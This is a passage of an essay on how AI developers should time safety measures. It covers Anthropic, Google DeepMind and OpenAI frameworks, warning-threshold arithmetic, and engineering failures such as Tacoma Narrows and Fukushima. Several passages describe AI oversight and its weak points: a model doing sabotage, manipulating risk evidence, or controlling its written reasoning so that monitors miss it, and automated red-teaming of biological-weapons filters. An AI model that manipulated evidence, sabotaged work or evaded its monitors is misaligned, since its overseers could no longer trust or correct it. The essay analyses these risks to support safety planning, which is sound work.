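By 2021 the Environment Agency had found that sea-level rise in the Thames Estuary had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. It also needed a better understanding of how it would manage the barrier's closures, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*. On 6 August 2026 it added a summary of the latest review, which covers 15 years, to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* collection (2023).

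Eleven days later, a Russian news report, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* story that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials blamed frequent use, which wears out the gates and interferes with repairs. The gates have closed more than 220 times, including 50 in 2013–14, and officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. The new dates are uncertain because they rest on anonymous remarks reported second-hand, but they fit the agency's concern in 2021.

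If the officials are right, the barrier could wear out while its gates are still high enough. Frequent closures strain the barrier separately from the height of the water, just as 2,000 code changes a day strain a checker separately from the difficulty of any one change. A planner who monitored only sea level would have missed this. The flexible plan lets London respond, but a decision in 2040 would leave only ten years to build a replacement if it is needed by 2050, compared with 30 if it is needed by 2070.

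### Provisions that are cheap now and hard to add later

Some provisions for AI resemble the garage's columns, because a company can make them fairly cheaply at the start but adding them later may be very expensive or impossible. Anthropic's published plans contain several. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out capability thresholds and the safety measures the company plans for each. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) turns many of these measures into goals, most with dates.

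Complete logs are the clearest case, because nobody can go back and record what a model did last year. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to be moving towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or other models. These records become more useful as the models that read them improve. If a model in 2028 can recognise a kind of sabotage that today's monitors miss, it can look for earlier cases in the logs from 2027, provided the company kept them. The company also has to store the logs where the models they describe can't edit them, and guard them against theft, since they would be a valuable target.

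Customers' conversations are harder to keep. Anthropic promises many customers that it will retain none of their data, and says that promising this to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier Roadmap goals, shows that the company finished an internal study of data retention in March 2026. It then decided against a new public goal, but said it had begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models. A company should probably settle its retention terms before such models arrive, because customers who have built a business on zero retention will resist a change.

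Filters need an interface that lets engineers replace them without rebuilding the service around them. In October 2024, Anthropic described such a design for its monitoring on the web page that records the history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, and engineers can add new models or further steps. The plan also called for regular updates to the filters. Between April and September 2026, the company's bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways past a filter, covered three generations of its filters for biological weapons.

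Engineers should also consider what information the interface passes on. If it passes only text, they can't later add a probe that reads the model's internal activity, as the first stage of the newest constitutional classifiers does. Passing on that activity from the start leaves room for such a probe, even if the current filter doesn't use the extra data.

Access is easier to widen than to narrow, so it makes sense to begin with vetted users and admit more as test results come in. Anthropic's 2024 plan included tiers of access, in which the company would check a partner's trustworthiness and purpose before relaxing any safeguards. A company needs such checks before it has a model that only some users should be able to use.

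Some security work takes so long that a company has to start before it knows how much it will need. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three ambitious security projects, and by April it had begun two. One was a small prototype of how Anthropic's work would run under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. The prototype let staff measure how much the restrictions reduced productivity and find out which systems would take longest to change. The other project checks that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would make it harder for an intruder to alter a model unnoticed. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal traffic of model outputs, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

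In October the company added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own. Moving a wall costs far less during design than after construction.

### Measures that improve with the model

Some safety measures get stronger when a company trains a better model, because the company can put the new model to work on them. One example is Anthropic's red-teaming, in which it attacks its own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways past its filters for biological weapons, and compared the results with the best human submissions to its bug bounties. Across 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

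Anthropic reached this goal almost three months early. It also wants AI to investigate attacks on its services with little or no human help by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If these systems can use each new model, their capacity should rise with the load, and the company may not have to redesign them every time.

However, attackers get better models too. Finding a hole in a filter in two days helps only if somebody closes it quickly. Engels and colleagues also found, in games they ran, that an overseer can gain less from greater general ability than its opponent does. A company therefore still has to test whether a measure is improving fast enough.

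The overseeing model may also be untrustworthy. Version 3.4 of the Anthropic policy warns that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, it may be able to manipulate the evidence, and calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. It seems safest to rely on a strong model for the problems it finds, since staff can check these, for example by confirming that a trick gets past a filter. They can't as easily confirm its report that a training run contains no sabotage, so the company would want separate evidence, such as whether the model reports flaws that staff planted.

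### When the next stage comes too late or never comes

Building a safety measure in stages fails if AI capabilities grow faster than the company can strengthen the measure. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If time horizons kept growing at METR's latest doubling time, they would increase about a hundredfold in two years.

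By October the prospects looked somewhat better. Anthropic had begun adding some of the required controls to its working systems and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but its prototype had not focused on physical security. Its Roadmap says AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. The target date for Anthropic's broadest programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027, which could be several months after such automation becomes possible.

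London's planners have far more time. If the barrier's first possible replacement date is 2050, they learned of it about 24 years in advance. They can review most of their indicators every five years because the sea will not rise much in between. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow about 100,000-fold in five years. An AI company can copy the plan's use of indicators, decision dates and alternative routes, but it needs a review with every new model. It also has to decide early about anything that takes years to build. Retraining a filter or tightening access might take days or weeks, so a company can reasonably wait for evidence before doing some of that work. If it also waits for evidence before starting an isolated data centre, it will probably finish the centre too late.

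An option can also go unused. If the load never arrives, the owner loses only what the provision cost, and Portugal's spending on its railway deck looked like such a loss for 33 years. It is worse if the load arrives and nobody acts. A garage owner earns money from each added level, but an AI company pays for a stronger safety measure while much of the benefit goes to other people. The freedom not to expand, which is an advantage for the garage owner, is a weakness for the public that relies on a safety measure.

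Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". By contrast, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

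Under the policy's entry on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, if a model can replace the scarce experts now needed to develop such a weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic's firm plan therefore covers more requests but doesn't promise the stronger protections needed against such attackers.

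Postponed work must also compete with whatever is urgent when it falls due. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for part of its isolated-network project from May to September, because it wanted the same people to speed up its other security improvements. That may well have been the right choice, and the company published its reasons. It also stopped routinely running a check of its training data that had found nothing beyond what its other reviews were already catching. A recent rerun on a sample again found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, and the rerun shows that the company can still use it. An extension that nobody has tried for a year may no longer fit the systems around it, so occasional rehearsals of the installation are worthwhile.

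Planning for later strengthening is hardest when nobody has invented the next stage. Builders know how to add a fifth level to a garage, and engineers know how to build another barrier across the Thames, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which measures future models will need or which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Logs and access to a model's internal activity are good provisions in this case because many possible future measures could use them. However, a space reserved for a future overseer cannot catch anything until the overseer exists. When a company calculates its safety margin, it should therefore count only the measures it has installed and tested, not ones that still depend on an unsolved research problem.

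## Setting warning thresholds early enough to act

A company that has postponed the next stage of a safety measure needs a warning threshold, a level of ability at which it starts building that stage. This has to be lower than the capability threshold, the level at which the company's policy calls for stronger protection. The problem is like reordering rice for a shop, where running out corresponds to reaching the capability threshold. If the shopkeeper counts the sacks once a week and a delivery takes two weeks, the shopkeeper has to reorder while there is still enough rice for three weeks, because the stock may drop below the reorder level just after a count.

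### The gap between the two thresholds

Suppose a company tests its models every i months and has a lead time of ℓ months, which is how long it needs to build, test and install the next measure. In the worst case, a model passes the warning threshold the day after a test. The company finds out i months later and finishes the new measure ℓ months after that. If capability doubles every d months, the gap must satisfy

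M ≥ 2^((i + ℓ)/d)

where M is the capability threshold divided by the warning threshold.

If tests are three months apart and safety measures take six months to build, the gap has to cover nine months of growth. M is then about 2.4 if capability doubles every 7 months, and about 5.7 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The checker discussed earlier can handle code from models with a time horizon of up to 48 hours. The company should start on a replacement when its models reach about 20 hours if time horizons grow at the slower rate, or 8.5 hours if they grow at the faster rate. If its present model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the company has five months before it needs to begin under the slower rate, but should have begun almost two months ago under the faster one.

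The testing interval and the building time affect M only through their sum. Testing every month instead of every three lowers M from 5.7 to 3.8, and so does shortening the building work from six months to four. More frequent testing is probably easier to arrange, but a thorough test can take weeks. A quicker monthly test can at least show when a thorough one is due.

The condition assumes that growth is smooth, tests are accurate and projects finish on time. A model that arrives five months ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's index, uses up five of the nine months. Allowing for such a jump raises M from 5.7 to about 15. If better tools would raise the model's measured time horizon by half, M rises to 8.5. If the six-month project takes nine months, M rises to 10. These errors need not all occur together, so multiplying the allowances would be excessive, but even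 the smallest raises M by half.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic promised to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the point where a model first triggered them and the dangerous level.

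In the worst case under the fourfold rule, a model falls just short of triggering one test and has almost four times the effective compute by the next. That leaves a factor of only 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. How long this margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic later gave a rough estimate of this growth. Between 2018 and 2024, the computation used to train the best models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements after training contributed a factor of 3, by an informal estimate. Together, these make about 35-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 2.3 months.

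At that rate, the sixfold buffer lasts six months and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks. If the three-month test comes first, about three months remain. Neither six weeks nor three months is long enough for a security project that takes six months.

Anthropic intended the buffer to let training continue safely while the tests ran, not to provide time to build stronger safety measures. It committed to pausing if those measures were not ready when a test triggered, until they were. If a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, the company would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would consider deleting them.

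This arrangement was sound in theory, but it would work only if the company was willing to stop. With a larger buffer, the company would have been less likely to need to stop.

### What replaced the number

In October 2024 Anthropic removed the sixfold figure and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, but kept the fourfold trigger. According to the change log for its policy, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The company also considered the science too immature to specify the buffer's size precisely.

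Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows almost sixfold in six months, so the longer interval would have used up nearly all of the old buffer. If growth were smooth, the fourfold trigger would prompt a test after about five months, but the company planned to track effective compute during pretraining. It had no metric for improvements from later training, so it used elapsed time for those instead. Those improvements could matter a lot, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but very different capabilities.

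The new rules did have the clear advantage that weak evidence counted in favour of more protection. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. For example, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. The testers also had to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next full round of testing, and leave a safety margin in case somebody stole or modified the model in the following months.

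That version also contained a warning threshold for AI research. When a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would aim to have its next security standard in place or nearly so, and would start testing for the full threshold. This was a good design because it tied the warning to specific actions. But going from two hours to eight takes two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the timing of the warning could vary by about seven months, which is longer than many lead times.

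### A threshold for the speed of progress

Version 3.4 of the policy no longer prescribes a fixed list of controls for each future level of capability, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. For each capability threshold, it now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make, for example that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The developer should be able to make that argument once such sabotage is merely plausible, so this threshold is already set somewhat early. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy does not specify how large the gap between a warning and a threshold should be.

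One threshold concerns automated research, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is for AI capability to advance twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continued progress seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

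Crossing this threshold makes every other warning come too late. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold. For a company that needs nine months to test and build, M would rise from about 5 to 27. A warning threshold that gave nine months' notice before the acceleration would give only four and a half months after it.

The doubling is also hard to recognise in time. A company can't measure a rate of progress from one model, and by the time it has several, the faster growth may have lasted for months. The threshold lies well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, and acknowledges that it has been hard to make measurable. The policy mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding protections,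 might be sensible. The condition above suggests that they are needed, and that they should measure something that changes before the overall rate does, such as how much of their research staff already delegate to models.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design its early-warning tests so that a model would pass them at least that far before reaching a critical capability level, the company's term for a capability threshold.

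The buffer therefore equalled the testing interval. A model that fell just short of triggering the tests in one round could reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to build protections. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind planned to gain that time by stopping. If protections weren't ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add precautions such as more precise tests.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) dropped the numbers for its safety buffer. It uses an "alert threshold" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often or move the threshold if progress is fast enough to make the buffer inadequate. This is the right response to a shorter doubling time, and Anthropic's sixfold figure had no such adjustment for ordinary growth. But without a stated size, nobody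 outside the company can tell when the buffer has become inadequate. Version 3.0, published that September, kept nearly the same wording. It also let the company base its alert for AI research on evidence of how much its own work was accelerating, rather than on test scores. Its stated reason is that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than the company does.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. The thresholds are still meant to cover the time until the next assessment. If "marginally" meant 10 percent, a model whose capability doubled every 3.6 months would cross the gap in about two weeks.

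The critical level for speeding up AI research has also changed since version 2.0. Under that version, a model met the level if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The current version drops the example and requires that a model has been used this way and that progress has accelerated as a result. The company can therefore confirm the level only after the acceleration has begun. To act in time, it depends on the alert threshold, which has no stated size.

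Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which lie below the critical ones and mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes them as a way to track some risks earlier. Reaching one leads to an assessment and protections in proportion to the risk, which could give the company more time to prepare for the critical level. Google DeepMind has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control, but not for cyberattacks.

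### OpenAI and Astra

Four months later, OpenAI had too little warning about cyberattacks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, and this version reduced the number of capability levels to two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, and it needs safeguards during development too. The High level can act as a warning for the Critical one, but both are defined in words, so nobody can calculate how many months of growth separate them.

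On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, describes it as the first model to reach that level.

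The public warning therefore came 25 days before the confirmation. For six months' notice of the August announcement, OpenAI would have needed a warning in early February. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the best models then had perhaps a third of their August capability. OpenAI may have begun preparing well before it announced anything, but according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, it was still strengthening the security of its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computation and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

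The case also shows why a warning test should trigger before a capability level is confirmed. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Waiting until it was confident would have delayed its response by more than three weeks.

Where a framework gives numbers, we can calculate how long the company would have had to build its safety measures after the latest possible warning. The table uses Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year for both companies, although Google DeepMind's rate may have been different.

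| Framework | Testing interval | Stated gap | Time left to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, 2023 | 4× effective compute, and every 3 months | 6× effective compute | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| Anthropic 2.2, 2025 | 4× effective compute or 6 months | No number | Unknown |
| Anthropic 3.4, 2026 | Report every 3–6 months, and for significantly stronger releases | No number | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, 2024 | 6× effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | Same as the interval | None |
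| Google DeepMind 3.1, 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after material changes | "Marginally earlier" | Unknown |

### The European safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter in the European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign the code to include a safety margin when deciding whether each serious risk from a model is acceptable. The margin must account for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that draw out too little of what the model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and the possibility that the safeguards fail.

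The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but doesn't set its size. Each of the four considerations can go into the calculation. For the company that needs nine months to test and build, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth after the assessment gives the factor of 5.7. If retesting an older model with better tools raised its time horizon by half, the factor becomes 8.5. If the true figure was also no more than 1.8 times the forecast in four out of five past forecasts over a similar period, including that allowance raises the factor to about 15.

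The capability threshold should account for possible safeguard failures. If a newly discovered trick could reduce the checker's limit from 48 hours to 36, the company should calculate its warning threshold from 36. Dividing by 15 gives about 2.4 hours, which the company's 12-hour model passed long ago.

When capabilities grow quickly compared with the time needed to build a safety measure, no future warning comes early enough, so the company should always be working on the next measure. It then needs tests mainly to decide how urgent that work is and whether to restrict the present model until the work is done.

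Leaving the size of the gap open was probably wise, because any fixed multiple in the Code would have become outdated quickly. A sixfold gap lasts 18 months when capability doubles every 7 months, but only 9 months when it doubles every 3.6. A regulator could instead ask a company for its testing interval, lead time and assumed doubling time, and check whether its gap follows from them. Under the current Code, two signatories could use gaps of very different sizes without either obviously breaking it.

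The Code's influence is visible in company documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law. Google DeepMind lists capability gains after an assessment and the failure of safeguards among the factors it "could" consider when judging the remaining risk, but this wording leaves it free to ignore them.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

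METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Twenty companies have made the commitment that calls for one. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

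The most common gaps included numerical limits on acceptable risk and capability thresholds for halting development. A warning threshold has little use without a threshold for halting, because the company has not decided what the warning is for.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may test more or less carefully than its framework requires. The criteria also come from older industries, where engineers know far more about how their systems fail, so a score near 100 percent may not be achievable for AI yet. But strict marking alone can't explain a median of 18 percent, because copying other companies' existing practices would nearly triple it.

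Vague plans for the protections also lengthen the lead time. Google DeepMind may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, because it can't always foresee what will be appropriate. In 2025 Anthropic said it would describe the standard after its current one in a future update. If a company needs two months to decide what to build and then six months to build it, the gap has to cover eleven months, including the testing interval. M then rises from 5.7 to 8.3.

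### Why developers gave up fixed buffers

The developers' main reply is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, which would make a warning level set sixfold below them ambiguous too. When Anthropic dropped its buffer, it argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger far below the level that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. There may also be a long period when a model is not clearly close to a threshold but nobody can rule out that it has crossed it.

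Critics of large buffers can point to thresholds that were wrong. Anthropic's first policy called for much stronger protection once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify the stronger protection, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests and faster preparation. Google DeepMind reached a similar view about misuse and removed its own autonomy threshold in 2025, covering most of the more advanced risk under its rules on deception. A large buffer below either threshold would have produced a false alarm even earlier.

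This is a good argument against treating six as exact, but a weaker one for having no number. Uncertainty about the dangerous level is one more error to allow for. If the checker might fail anywhere between 24 and 96 hours, the company should calculate its warning threshold from 24, or at least from a figure well below the middle of that range. Two of the three quantities in the condition are also unambiguous, because a company knows how often it tests and can look up how long its last security project took.

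How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Under Anthropic's first policy, a test result could stop a training run, which gave the company a strong reason to avoid setting the thresholds too low. A false alarm does much less harm if it only starts preparatory work. The company then has a stronger sandbox some months early, and with capability growing this fast, it will probably need that sandbox anyway. Companies could therefore set such warnings very early and reserve drastic responses, such as stopping training, for a higher threshold. They would still have to keep the warnings few enough for staff to take them seriously.

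### Checking a stated buffer

Suppose a company tests every three months and keeps a fourfold buffer below each capability threshold. Fourfold growth is two doublings, which take 7.2 months at METR's latest rate. Subtracting the three months between tests leaves 4.2 months. Anthropic allowed about a month to finish the tests and decide what to do in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. With the same allowance, the company would have about three months to build its safety measures.

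The next step is to compare those three months with how long similar work has actually taken, including delays. If the company's last major sandbox improvement took six months, the buffer is about three months too short. The company could widen it to about sevenfold, keep a partly finished sandbox ready, or have a temporary restriction it can apply within days, such as cutting off the model's internet access. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed temporary measures of this kind, including blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, if they gave the same level of assurance.

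The unit also needs checking, because a fourfold increase in effective compute and a fourfold increase in time horizon are different amounts of capability growth. A company that runs full tests only before a public release might also use a model internally for months before comparing it with the threshold.

A company can also shrink the buffer by raising the alert threshold, even if its models haven't changed. Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Anthropic's first policy allowed something similar when a test proved too cautious. These changes can be correct, since early tests are often too cautious. But if a company raises the threshold each time a model reaches it, the threshold no longer works as a warning. A company that changes a threshold should publish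 the old level, the new level and the evidence for the change, and someone who isn't responsible for the release date should approve it.

Finally, a useful framework specifies who starts work on the day of the warning, what budget and staff they can use, and which measure they will build first. If the only stated response is further assessment, the lead time for building a safety measure has not begun.

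## Preparing for growth that breaks the design assumptions

A warning threshold can track only a capability that someone has thought to measure, and a safety margin protects only against the kind of failure its designers had in mind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was more than strong enough for the loads its engineers had calculated, but a 42-mile-an-hour wind destroyed it four months after it opened in July 1940.

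The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had moved up and down in the wind since the builders hung it. On the morning of 7 November 1940 it was rising and falling 38 times a minute when the motion slowed and turned into a twist that tilted the roadway 45 degrees to each side. About an hour later most of the main span fell into Puget Sound. The federal inquiry concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) that the engineers had designed the bridge well for static forces, including the steady push of the wind. But its deck was far more flexible than that of any other long suspension bridge and could absorb little of the energy of motion, so once it began to twist in a strong wind, the twisting tended to grow. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the inquiry's conclusions.

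Extra strength against a steady push would have done little to stop this. A static safety factor of 10 would have been no more informative than a factor of 2, because the calculation leaves out motion. The inquiry doubted that even the additional stay ropes under study at the time could have offset such a flexible deck. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, responds to wind differently because it has open trusses 33 feet deep and roadway grates that let the wind through.

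### How success stretched bridge designs

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 accidents, which the forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises. They picked out a series of bridge failures: a cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows, and steel box girders around 1970. Engineers had been building all these types of bridge successfully for years. Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had provided the strength the accepted method required, and that the bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Quebec fits this only partly, since its designers had also got the weight wrong.

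A factor that hardly matters in the first small versions of a design can become decisive as later versions grow. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew in the 1850s that wind had wrecked earlier suspension bridges, so he stiffened his decks with trusses and stays. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind-driven motion and gradually left out the trusses and stays. The main span at Tacoma Narrows was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than double the ratio of the George Washington Bridge. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge.

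Henry Petroski, an engineer writing in American Scientist (2004), recounts that the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its form of construction but practically admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges appeared to work. An AI developer may reason the same way after several successive models have passed the same oversight without trouble.

Sibly and Walker studied accidents, so their series doesn't show how often engineers stretch a design without an accident. They also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, but offered this only as a point for discussion. Petroski used the interval to predict a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, but none collapsed. He instead counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, as fulfilling the prediction because they swayed so badly that they had to close, though that is a weaker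 outcome than the one he predicted.

The footbridges illustrate the mechanism well. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and designers had ignored this because it had never caused trouble. When these bridges began to sway, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal such problems, but it still swayed on its opening day.

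When a monitor reads a model's written reasoning, the factor its designers neglected may be the model's control over what it writes, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Early models probably had so little of this control that nobody needed to test for it.

### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami about 13 metres high towards two nuclear power stations, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down. Onagawa, which was closer to the epicentre, suffered minor damage. The table draws on the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) and on *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (2012) by Sasagawa and Hirata, two engineers at the company that owns Onagawa.

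| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the epicentre** | 150 km | 80 km |
| **First estimate of the highest wave** | 3.1 m | About 3 m |
| **Later official estimates** | 5.7 m (2002), 6.1 m (2009) | 9.1 m (1987), 13.6 m (2002) |
| **Height of the main site** | 10 m for reactors 1–4, 13 m for 5–6 | 14.8 m |
| **Height of the seawater pumps** | 4 m | 14.8 m |
| **Wave in 2011** | About 13 m | About 13 m |

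The main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi had a respectable margin on paper, standing more than three times as high as the wave in the original permit, but the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling had a factor of only 1.3. Onagawa's site had a factor of nearly 5. That larger margin saved the plant from a wave that nobody had predicted when they chose the site, so ordinary margins can protect against surprises if they are large enough.

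Onagawa's planners got their 3-metre tsunami estimate from old documents and interviews. They also set up a committee of nine experts, who argued that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, could raise a higher wave, and advised that a site level of about 15 metres would be enough. The committee was largely confirming a height that the company's own comparison of site levels had already favoured. That height was only just enough in 2011, when the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and left the site less than a metre above the tsunami's peak.

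The plants also differed in how much they lost at once. At Fukushima Daiichi the earthquake cut all the outside power lines, and the flood then ruined pumps, electrical panels, backup batteries and generators. These were separate defences against overheating, but most stood low enough for the same flood to reach them. One generator at reactor 6 kept working because it was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps, and its electrical panel was undamaged. It supplied reactors 5 and 6 until both had shut down safely. Onagawa lost two generators to flooding but had others, and one of its five outside power lines still worked.

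Forecasters had underestimated the 2011 earthquake partly because of how they measured magnitude. An older scale levels off at around 8, much as a model's score levels off once it has solved nearly every task in a test. The earthquake measures 8.2 on that scale and 9.0 or 9.1 on the modern one. The official hazard map also divided the region into zones and left out earthquakes that rupture several at once. An AI company that assesses hacking, persuasion and autonomy separately could similarly overlook a harm that needs all three.

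The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, acted on small increases in its tsunami estimates that fitted its assumptions but postponed action on a large one that contradicted them. In 2008 its trial calculations gave a wave of up to 10.2 metres, with water reaching 15.7 metres on part of the site, very close to what happened three years later. TEPCO responded by asking for more studies, which it expected to take until about 2012. By contrast, it raised some of its pumps when the estimate went up to 5.7 metres, and did so again at 6.1.

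Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the design earthquake was grossly underestimated. The National Research Council is more cautious about what TEPCO could have achieved in three years. It thinks sealing the entrances or putting backup equipment on higher ground might not have been enough, but could have reduced the damage and given the operators more time.

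### The storm New Orleans prepared for

Congress authorised new hurricane defences for New Orleans in 1965. The Army Corps of Engineers based the height of the walls and levees on a model storm called the Standard Project Hurricane, which it expected about once in 200 years, according to the local news site The Lens. Congress amended the law seven times between 1974 and 2000 but did not change the standard of protection.

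Even if the estimate was right, a storm at least that severe had an 18 percent chance of coming within 40 years. If the true rate was once in 100 years, the chance was 33 percent. Hurricane Katrina came in August 2005, 40 years after the law.

The Corps-led official investigation found that the designs still relied on the Corps' 1965 definition of the storm, and that the designers had given little thought to anything worse. Where water flowed over unprotected earth levees, it washed them away, letting in far more water than might have come over the top. Four sections of floodwall gave way before the water reached their tops. The water had pushed them outwards and opened a gap between the wall and the soil, which the design calculations did not include. Designing for a more up-to-date storm would have led to higher walls, but higher walls with the same gap could still have failed early.

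### Engineering for loads outside the design basis

Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a sudden, severe failure just beyond the design basis. At Fukushima Daiichi, the cliff edge was at a tsunami height of about 10 metres, the level of the main buildings. A 9-metre wave would have flooded the seawater pumps, but much of the electrical equipment inside the buildings might have survived.

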